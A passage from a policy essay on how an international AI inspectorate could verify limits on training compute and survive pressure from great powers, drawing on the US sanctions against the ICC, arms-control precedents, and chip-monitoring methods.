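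A listing freezes a person's American assets and bars Americans from dealing with him or her. After the December 2025 listings, OFAC's *General License No. 11* gave businesses 30 days to end their dealings with the two judges. Businesses had to put any money they owed the judges into a blocked account.

Foreign companies have reason to be careful too. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Publishes Regulations to Implement the Executive Order Imposing Sanctions*, a law firm's guide, explains that they can be liable for causing an American to break the rules. The United States can also sanction them for giving a sanctioned person "material support". No Peace Without Justice (2026), a campaign group that supports the court, says that banks around the world routinely close accounts that the law does not require them to close. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email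 account and the use of his British bank accounts. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court, but this did not directly address Khan's own account.

In July 2026 the State Department announced a campaign to "dismantle" the court. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *CICC Statement / Defending Justice* (2026) notes that it included cancelling visas and trying to persuade members to withdraw their support. Sanctions on the whole court followed on 9 October. Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that they froze any assets the court had in the United States and gave American companies six months to end their business with it. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

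Losing its banks may hurt the court more than losing its software. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut it off from dollars and American financial services. But on the same day, the Treasury issued a licence that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. This comes from Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. If the summary is accurate, the court's American software depends on a licence that the Treasury can withdraw.

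The court had started preparing before October. It replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product, and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance. It also paid staff months in advance, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). But European suppliers can leave too. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court in September, the Russian technology site CNews (2026) reported.

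The members' assembly moved its annual meeting from New York to The Hague and cut it from eleven days to eight. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) attributes the changes to the sanctions on officials and to American visa limits that would have kept out some delegates and many campaign groups. Some of those affected have gone to court. Human Rights Watch and three other groups filed a suit in August (*US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials*, 2026), and three of the sanctioned judges are also suing, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

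The court's member governments have been more cautious. The Assembly of States Parties (2025) called the June 2025 listings "regrettable". *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 the 125 members unanimously agreed on terms for diplomatic contacts with Washington. They hoped to soften or delay the sanctions, which were due to take full effect on 7 April 2027. An earlier article, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026), reports that the members had no concrete plans to amend the court's treaty. But several diplomats said privately that the members could clarify the court's power to prosecute the leaders of countries that have not joined. Washington might therefore get part of what it wants without closing the court.

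The United States objects that the ICC claims power over citizens of a country that never joined it. An AI inspectorate that inspected only its own members would avoid this objection. But the sanctions don't depend on the target being a court, so they would work just as well against the inspectorate if Washington found another reason to use them. In an interview for *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggests that the administration may see the ICC as an "institutional pilot" for pressure on other organisations, though this is speculation about its motives.

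### Immunity, banks and computers

Officials of international organisations normally have immunity, so courts cannot try them for what they do at work. Sanctions get around this immunity because they need no trial. They forbid other people to deal with the official.

An AI treaty could forbid members from sanctioning inspectors for their official work. The ban would need an automatic penalty, since members of the IAEA and the OPCW already promise not to influence inspectors but face no set penalty if they do. For example, a member that sanctioned an inspector could lose its seat on the council until it lifted the sanctions. This might deter a government annoyed by one report, but it would not deter one ready to leave the treaty.

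Treaties can deal with visas more easily. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, members approve a list of inspectors in advance and give them visas that last at least two years. Once a state receives notice of an inspection, it can no longer reject members of the team. An AI treaty could also limit how many inspectors a state may reject in a year. Under such a limit, Iran's decision in 2023 to bar about a third of the IAEA's core team would have been a clear violation rather than an unusual use of a legal right.

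The host country has to do most of the practical work of keeping a sanctioned organisation running. In November 2026 the Netherlands was still looking for a way to keep the ICC's payments flowing, a task its foreign minister called "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). Before any dispute arises, an AI inspectorate's host could agree to provide an account at the central bank, health insurance for staff, police protection, and help against hackers like that which Dutch intelligence gave the OPCW in 2018.

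A commercial bank may drop a customer because it fears losing access to dollars. Washington would probably hesitate longer before punishing an ally's central bank. An account there would let the inspectorate pay salaries and rent in the host's currency, but it would still have to pay for flights, hotels and equipment abroad. The European Union's blocking statute can forbid European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but a host should not rely on it. After 2018 it failed to keep large European companies in Iran, because they cared more about their American business.

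Unlike the court, an AI inspectorate would depend on advanced chips, because it may need to repeat parts of a training run on its own computers to check a company's account of it. Baker and colleagues say that this would take small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure. The best chips for the job are American designs, so the inspectorate should own its clusters outright, keep spare parts, and use software it can maintain itself. Renting computing power from an American cloud company would be cheaper, but the company might be forced to stop providing it.

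### Borrowed experts and company insiders

Governments will offer to lend experts to an AI inspectorate, which will be tempted to accept because it may be unable to match industry salaries. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. But foreign intelligence services gained access to UNSCOM's work through the specialists it borrowed, and an engineer on loan from a government or a company has a reason to please whoever will decide on his or her next job.

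The inspectorate could pay market salaries to a small technical team and have less specialised staff do the counting and site visits. Twenty engineers at $1 million each would cost $20 million, a fifth of the $100 million budget in the earlier example, which is expensive but possible. The inspectorate could then borrow staff only rarely. It could limit how many came from any one country, pay them itself, and bar them from inspecting the lender or its main rival. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which they say already drives out experienced people.

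Employees of AI companies may be the best source on a hidden training run. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes are simple enough to start now, unlike most technical methods. Reports would be narrow and confidential, so an employee could disclose a violation to the inspectorate without publishing company secrets. How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

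The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting it and decides independently. The chance that at least one reports it is then about 87 percent if 200 people know, but only about 18 percent if 20 do. People in a closely watched project do not decide independently, so the real chances could be much lower. As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, fewer people may need to know.

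A treaty could require every member to protect these employees from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. This would help when a company cheats without its government's knowledge. If the government runs the project, it can call the disclosure espionage and arrest the employee. The inspectorate would then need other members to offer residence to the employee and close family. Outside informants may need help too, since the American sanctions connected with the ICC also cover a UN expert and three Palestinian rights groups, as ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer* (2026) reports.

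### Monitoring without inspectors

A government that expels inspectors can disconnect most of the equipment they leave behind. It cannot easily erase information that other countries already hold.

| Method | Available now | Untested or unsolved | Could the inspected government switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Counting by hand, and sales and export records | Finding smuggled or secretly made chips | It can stop new counts but not erase old ones |
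| Attestation by the chips | Some security features on existing chips | Keeping a state from tampering with chips it controls | Yes, by disconnecting them |
| Network taps and power sensors at the site | Some suitable parts | Working out reliably what the chips were doing | Yes |
| Power-grid data | Utilities' own records | Telling AI training from other uses | Yes, or it can falsify them |
| Satellite images | Government and commercial satellites | Seeing what happens inside a building | Not other countries' satellites |
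| Sealed logs in several countries | Encryption and secure storage | Running the whole system between rivals | It can stop new entries but not recall old ones |
| Data sent to all members at once | The test-ban network does this | Doing it without exposing AI secrets | It can stop sending |
| Inspections triggered by anomalies | Members could agree on a formula | Keeping false alarms low | It cannot stop the alarm but can refuse the visit |

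#### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend following the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Distributed training, in which chips in different places work on one model, increasingly lets several small sites, which are harder to find, do the work of a large one. Inspectors would count the chips once and install cameras to check that none left. If a government later expelled the inspectors, the last count would still limit how many chips it could be hiding. For a country that imports all its chips, exporters' records would show roughly how many it had added since. China makes some of its own, so the count there would go out of date faster unless inspectors could also watch the factories.

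Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would each send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,500 kilometres, and combining the times from several servers can narrow the area. The chip signs its replies with a secret key. A government that extracted the key could put it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Current chips may not protect the key from a state that has them in its own laboratory.

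A government could also disconnect the chips. The inspectorate would notice at once that they had stopped sending data, and the treaty could treat an unexplained gap as a violation. But the inspectorate would not know what the chips did afterwards.

#### Watching what the chips do

Devices outside the chips might win more trust, because an inspected country could examine them before letting them in. A network tap copies the data that chips send one another, and a separate secure computer checks whether the traffic matches the declared work. Sensors could measure power use for the same purpose. Baker and colleagues say such devices could work in existing data centres, but that the analysis still has unsolved technical problems. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on for chips in less than two years. Some versions would destroy the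 chip if anyone tampered with them.

The most practical idea may be to slow down the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry enough data to answer users' questions but too little for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors would not need to see any code. A government that expelled the inspectors could restore the fast links, but it would have to rewire the data centre first, which would give other countries some time to react.

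Power use is easier to see from outside. A site with 100,000 current chips needs roughly 200 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. The images cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement. The inspectorate should buy images from companies in several countries, because a government can order its own companies to withhold them.

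Two rivals can agree not to interfere with each other's satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses against such interference and seven against hiding things from satellites and other sensors. All 17 were in treaties between two countries, but the team suggests that a multilateral AI treaty should include similar protection.

#### Keeping the records elsewhere

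Data centres could record what their chips do and send encrypted copies of the logs to several countries, none of which could read them alone. For example, the key could be split into five parts, any three of which would open a log after a formal accusation. If the host government later expelled inspectors, the old logs would still be available.

An inspected government would worry that someone might break the encryption years later. It could instead send only a short mathematical fingerprint of each log and keep the log at home. An altered log would no longer match its fingerprint, so the government could not rewrite its records unnoticed, though it could still destroy them. Full copies protect the evidence better but put secrets at greater risk, so two suspicious powers would probably begin with fingerprints.

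Sending an AI inspectorate's results to every member at the same time would stop its head, or a powerful member, from suppressing a bad one. The test-ban organisation already shares its raw data this way. The inspectorate could not safely do the same, because raw data from a chip cluster reveals much more about its owner than seismic data reveals about a country. It would have to share brief conclusions instead, such as whether the chip use at each declared site had been explained.

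#### Alarms instead of accusations

Nobody has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, partly because governments do not want to accuse a powerful state or its friends. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual data should trigger an inspection automatically. For instance, the members might agree that inspectors visit any site where more than a set share of chip time is unexplained. A council could cancel the visit only by a large majority, as under the chemical weapons treaty.

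*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, also favours automatic triggers. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their checks and concluded that deep access and good triggers matter most. That conclusion follows partly from their choice to give both features extra weight. A high score does not make an agreement last. The four highest-scoring agreements were the START I, New START and INF treaties between Washington and Moscow and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, and none is still working.

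False alarms would be the main practical problem. If 200 data centres reported every week and 1 percent of the reports raised a false alarm, inspectors would have to investigate about 100 a year. Governments would soon call this harassment. The inspectorate could first demand an explanation within a day or two and send a team only if the answer did not account for the data. Members should agree on the alarm thresholds before any alarm is raised, because a great power under suspicion would argue that they were too strict.

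### How quickly a forbidden run could finish

Daley points out that detection has to come before the model is finished. Once a developer has trained and copied it, other countries can learn of the violation but can no longer prevent it. The time available for detection depends on the number of chips, their speed and the limit in the treaty.

Take 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40 percent of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Chips fall short of their theoretical speed in training because they spend time waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so together they perform

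100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

In 18 months they perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips each have a theoretical speed of roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the same precision, so at 40 percent of that speed each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The largest data centres also have several times as many chips.

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and California's law on advanced AI models applies above 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties on developers, but neither bans training above its threshold.

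| Chips | In 90 days | In 18 months | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 Blackwells | 8 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 500,000 Blackwells | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 6 hours | 2 days |

The IAEA is supposed to check uranium like Iran's missing stock once a month. Monthly visits would be too slow to enforce an AI limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer with 100,000 Blackwell chips could complete a run of that size and still have more than two weeks to hide the evidence before the next visit. The 12 hours' notice in the Chemical Weapons Convention would be fast enough if inspectors were let in on time, but a government could delay them by arguing about access at the gate.

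Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites for about 18 months. If a government shut out AI inspectors for that long, it could use 100,000 Blackwell chips to do about nine training runs the size of Grok 4's. Returning inspectors could find every chip in place, but counting them wouldn't show how they had been used. Unlike missing uranium, a finished model can fit on a few storage drives.

A higher limit would give inspectors more time. The same 100,000 Blackwells would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁷, so a treaty that banned only enormous runs would be much easier to verify. But better methods keep making smaller runs more capable, and companies can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. Daley accepts training compute as a warning sign for now but expects that inspectors will need to watch other things later.

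The calculation also shows how accurate the records must be. Over 90 days, 5 percent of the work done by 100,000 Blackwells is about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. If that much were unexplained, it could include a secret run four times the European threshold, but less than half the Californian one. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to account for almost 99 percent of the chips' time.

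### Filterability

Inspectors who track almost every hour of a cluster's work will learn a great deal about its owner. Daley gives several examples. Gaps in chip availability show how reliable a country's computing is, and a series of attestations can show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Someone who combines these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers may be able to guess when the next model will be ready.

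Daley therefore asks for "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore whatever else they see is not enough. UNSCOM's listening devices met neither requirement, since they also picked up messages about Saddam Hussein's safety and Iraq could not see what the Americans kept.

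Without such a filter, a country that fears spying may restrict the data it provides. Its rival then becomes less sure that it is complying and demands more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better analysis software may not help, because it would be better at finding secrets as well as forbidden runs. The inspected country also has to consider future software, since others may keep the data for years.

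Cryptographers have tools for parts of this. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true, such as "this run stayed below the limit", without revealing anything else. A secure area inside a chip can run a test that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's secrets. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says no one yet knows whether any system could do this for a whole treaty against a hostile state. He wants independent teams to attack the proposed systems and publish how uncertain their results are, but not details that would help someone cheat.

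Faster reporting makes secrets harder to keep. One report a year on a country's total chip use would reveal little but arrive far too late, while hourly figures would arrive quickly but reveal much more. Each site could instead send a short daily signal that its monitor was working and had found no violation. A rival would learn almost nothing from a long series of identical signals, and a change would be visible within a day. Everyone would have to trust the device that produced the signal, so both powers would need to examine its design, choose devices at random for testing, and keep them sealed afterwards.

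Filters could keep the treaty from adding much to what a country's intelligence services already know about its rival, but they cannot stop the country from learning more in other ways. Some governments would still refuse, especially if one data centre handled both commercial and military work.

### Redactions and delays

An inspected state will also want a say in what inspectors publish. Some redactions would be reasonable, since a detailed report on a data centre could expose military work or help a rival build better models. But a state could also use redactions to remove the evidence against it. An AI treaty could let inspectors mark each redaction and add a statement, which the state could not remove, on whether the missing material made them more or less confident.

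Delays also need a firm limit. A disputed training run may take 12 days, so a government that could postpone the report by a month would not need to censor it.

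## Would the United States and China accept such a body?

Protected directors, cash reserves and automatic alarms would make an AI inspectorate harder to stop, but they would also give the United States and China reasons to stay out. These two countries have most of the chips and leading laboratories that inspectors would need to see, and nobody can make them join. If they will accept only a body they can shut down, a better-protected one could have very little to inspect, even if many other countries joined.

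Great powers have joined inspectorates in which they have no veto. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the OPCW and the IAEA. But the OPCW checks that its members have given up a weapon they agreed to abandon, and the IAEA mostly inspects other countries. Washington and Moscow used their own inspectors to check each other's nuclear missile bases, without an international body. An AI inspectorate would combine the hardest parts of these arrangements, because independent officials would closely examine a technology that the United States and China both rely on and intend to keep.

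### Who controls the chips

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's AI computing capacity equals that of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch's data on chip owners, estimates that China has about 11 percent of the world's AI chips, measured by electrical power. Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's, so China's share of computing performance may be lower still.

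Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60 percent of the total, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Inspectors could cover much of the world's compute by dealing with a few companies, but nearly all of those companies are under US jurisdiction.

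China is trying to build its own supply of AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and expect Huawei to produce roughly 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

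Even so, the United States could not safely ignore China's chips. A tenth of the world's capacity would equal 1.7 million H100s, many times what a large training run needs. Poleg calculates from Epoch's database that the two countries also account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind the most advanced models. A treaty that both signed would therefore cover almost all the training of such models.

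The imbalance gives the two countries different reasons to hesitate. The United States can already limit China's AI development without limiting its own. In November 2026 it moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). An equal ceiling on training would also restrict the United States more, because it has the hardware for larger runs. China has more to gain from such a ceiling, but Washington would learn from a full register of China's chips how many restricted ones China had obtained and how well the export controls were working.

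### What each side would gain and lose

Before joining, a government has to weigh its rival's restraint against the cost of its own restraint and the cost of being inspected. In simple terms it should join if

p × R > L + S + C

Here R is the value of the rival's restraint, and p is the chance that the inspectorate can confirm that restraint when it matters. L is what the government loses by restraining itself, S is what it loses if its secrets are exposed, and C is what it loses by giving up control, meaning the power to block an inspection or a finding it dislikes.

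The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why a high p tends to bring a high S. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and rivals keep arming even though an agreement would leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. UNSCOM's eavesdropping in Iraq is a clear example, because it could expose Saddam Hussein as well as his weapons.

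Someone who studies how a laboratory trains a model may learn how to train a better one. Missile inspections mostly lacked this risk, because counting missiles teaches an inspector little about how to build them. Even cooperation on AI safety can leak useful knowledge. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test that measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, which a developer could reuse to train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally has also occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of chips.

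Exposed secrets could do serious political damage in late 2026. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An American president who proposed letting foreign inspectors into the data centres that run Nvidia's chips would have faced questions about spying.

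Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. He thinks inspection methods that protect private data could reduce the remaining worries to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control, but engineers would have to develop those methods first. He also warns that governments would probably accept less of a burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a fairly low priority. That had changed somewhat by 2026, when AI was on the agenda of repeated meetings between the American and Chinese presidents.

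### Why a right to break the inspectorate costs both sides

A nervous government might ask for a way out, such as a veto over findings or a mandate that expires every year, so that it would lose less control. But its rival would demand the same, and then neither could count on the inspectorate when they most needed it. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect one state's decision. The rival's restraint is worth 100 points if the state could be certain of it.

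| | Neither side can break it | Either side can break it | Neither can, but the state fears losing control more | Same fear, with secrets better protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's verified restraint | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Own restraint | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Exposed secrets | −20 | −20 | −20 | −5 |
| Lost control | −30 | −5 | −50 | −50 |
| Total | 10 | −5 | −10 | 5 |

In the second column, a state gains 25 points from the right to break the inspectorate but loses 40, because its chance of confirming the rival's restraint falls from 80 to 40 percent. The right is worth having only if the state values the control it keeps more than the assurance it loses. A state may, for example, if it cares little about what its rival does, but then it has little reason to sign a treaty at all.

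The third column shows the main difficulty in designing a robust inspectorate. A government that greatly fears losing control will refuse to join, and offering it a way out may not help, because the breakable version also scores below zero. In this example, better protection for secrets makes the agreement acceptable without weakening the inspectorate. Real governments will not assign points like this, but they face the same choice over which drawback to reduce.

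A state that plans to cheat would also ask for a way out. Its rival could not easily tell whether the request came from caution or dishonesty, and would sometimes have to assume dishonesty.

No treaty can stop a great power from expelling inspectors or leaving, but a strong design can force that state to break the agreement openly. Late dues, unfilled posts and cancelled visits can weaken an inspectorate for years before other governments agree that anything is wrong, whereas an expulsion is visible the same day. A rival would need such a prompt warning to respond in time, because a forbidden training run may take less than two weeks.

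A right of appeal could give a worried government some control without halting inspections. An inspected state could challenge a finding before independent experts, who would have to answer within days. The state could still lose the appeal, but it would have less reason to fear a careless or biased inspector.

### An inspectorate like the OPCW

The most demanding proposal is a new treaty with equal duties for every member and challenge inspections that no single country can block. The statement by 21 countries and the European Commission in September 2026 could lead to something like this. Stanciuc reports that the statement suggests a body to set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds. It leaves open how that body would vote and whom it would inspect. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments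 can constrain frontier AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

This kind of inspectorate would probably survive a great power's hostility, as the OPCW has survived Russia's. But no state has ever used the OPCW's challenge inspections. The OPCW could also still do useful work in Syria while its relations with Russia were terrible. An AI inspectorate has no equivalent of Syria, so it would have little left to do if the United States or China shut it out.

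Equal duties are the proposal's main strength and the main obstacle to starting it. They would give each power the assurance it wants about the other, but would require both to accept inspections neither has ever faced.

### An agency like the IAEA

An agency could instead start with modest powers and expand them later. The open letter *An IAEA for AI* favours this approach. Baker's history also supports it, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

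The United States and China might readily join such an agency if it exempted them from inspection, much as the nuclear powers need not accept IAEA safeguards. But it would then inspect countries with few advanced chips and leave out the two that mattered most. A hostile great power could do the agency little damage, because the agency would already have had little access to that country.

Other countries might also resent the arrangement. In 128 past arms control agreements, monitored states usually had heavier duties when monitors had more power, but their own power to contest findings did not increase as much. Agreements between two parties had the most intensive inspections. Agreements among many countries gave members more chances to consult and complain, but gave inspectors less power to inspect.

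Counting a treaty's clauses does not show which countries have to meet its obligations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild by this measure, but its compulsory inspections apply only to countries without nuclear weapons. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and later built nuclear weapons. An AI agency could lose members for the same reason if poorer countries had to report every chip while American and Chinese laboratories reported nothing.

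Agencies can attract countries by offering them something in return. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy, and the OPCW supports the peaceful use of chemistry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests sharing safe AI applications for the same reason. Xinhua reported that governments at a November 2026 summit in Barbados wanted a minimum level of computing power from shared regional pools of chips. These benefits could bring in many smaller countries, but the United States and China already have the technology and would not join to get it.

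### Verification between the United States and China first

Washington and Beijing could also check each other before anyone built a larger organisation. Great powers have usually verified agreements about their own weapons this way. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 methods of checking compliance in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties themselves applied 58 of the 61 methods (95 percent). In agreements with more members, they applied 53 percent and international bodies applied the rest.

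International bodies carried out only 21 percent of all the checks, but they carried out nine of the 13 challenge checks, which followed an accusation by one side against another. Thirteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but a plausible explanation is that other governments have more reason to believe an independent inspector than to believe the accused state's main rival.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with each government's oversight of its own AI laboratories, and preparing an international inspectorate for later. The first step would avoid sending foreigners into sensitive sites. But if the American government alone checks American laboratories, China has to trust its results. The two countries would still need some way to verify each other's oversight.

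Shih, Song and colleagues (Safe AI Forum, 2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, study what the two countries could do together, including how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives an example of a checkable claim, that a particular group of chips is only answering users' requests and not training a model. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods differ in maturity and that companies and governments still have to test them and agree on which are acceptable.

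Supporters disagree about how ambitious the first step should be. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours limited exchanges about ways to test models for dangerous abilities and about new threats, though RAND's warning about reusable tests applies here. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to slow development so that safety work can catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by both countries that would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track chips.

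Bilateral checks work well while both sides want them. Baker found no known major failures in the inspection systems of the INF, START and New START treaties, though all three treaties have ended. If one of the two powers turns hostile, there are no other members to pay the staff, preserve the records or defend the inspectors. The breakdown would at least be obvious, so neither side would go on relying on an inspectorate that had stopped working.

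Other countries would gain less from this arrangement. They would have to take the two powers' word about each other's compliance, and if the United States accused China of a secret training run, they would have no neutral finding to consult. Such disputes can be hard to settle even when an independent network has data, as happened when the United States accused China in 2026 of having conducted a nuclear test.

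### A coalition of willing states

Countries could also begin without either great power. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia should help lead this work because it has no frontier laboratories. A country with its own laboratories might inspect them too leniently, or use inspections to copy a rival's methods. Australia also has experience with the nuclear test ban treaty. It led the move that rescued the treaty in 1996 and hosts 21 of its monitoring facilities.

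By the article's own admission, Beijing would probably not see Australia, a close American ally, as neutral. The article's case for Australia as a place to test equipment is stronger. Australia has 160 data centres, with another 90 in development, and early research suggests that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other work. A coalition could test methods for verifying AI, as scientists once did for the nuclear test ban, and the great powers could use the results later even if they had not joined at the start.

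A hostile great power could not shut down the coalition by leaving, because it would never have been a member. But the coalition, like the governments that replaced the North Korea panel, could not send inspectors into countries that had not joined. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, so if it did not join, inspectors would see only a small part of the world's AI computing.

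Washington could also put pressure on the members through the AI they use. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had lost access because of an American decision in which Europe had no say. The decision was unrelated to inspections, but a coalition that depended on American chips and models would have to consider that something similar could happen to it.

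### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments made several promises about AI in 2026, and none of them would let a foreign inspector into an American or Chinese data centre.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who supported it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Dialogue on AI | United States and China | Talks between the two governments |
| 16 July | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | An organisation in Shanghai to promote cooperation and governance |
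| 22 September | Statement on frontier AI | 21 countries and the European Commission | A call for mandatory testing and a possible body to verify compliance |
| 26 September | Channel for AI incidents | United States and China | A way to contact each other after an incident |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts |
| 23 November | António Guterres's appeal | The UN Secretary-General | A request for a framework with independent oversight within a year |

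President Trump sounded the most hostile to international rules. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he also promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology. At home he had preferred a voluntary approach, and in September he brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

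But Trump did accept some agreements with China. The September summit in Washington produced the channel for AI incidents but no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Neither step requires inspections, but they suggest that Washington is more open to direct arrangements with Beijing than to a global inspectorate, which slightly favours starting with the two powers.

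China spoke more warmly about cooperation. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi asked for joint efforts to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific mechanism for doing this. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing had also presented the AI dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. China clearly supports talks, but nobody can yet tell whether it would accept foreign inspectors.

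China's own World AI Cooperation Organization does not settle whether the two countries would accept a verification body. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 29 countries that signed the organisation's founding agreement include Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. If China assigned verification to this organisation, Washington would have the same objection to its Shanghai headquarters as Beijing would have to an inspectorate run by American allies.

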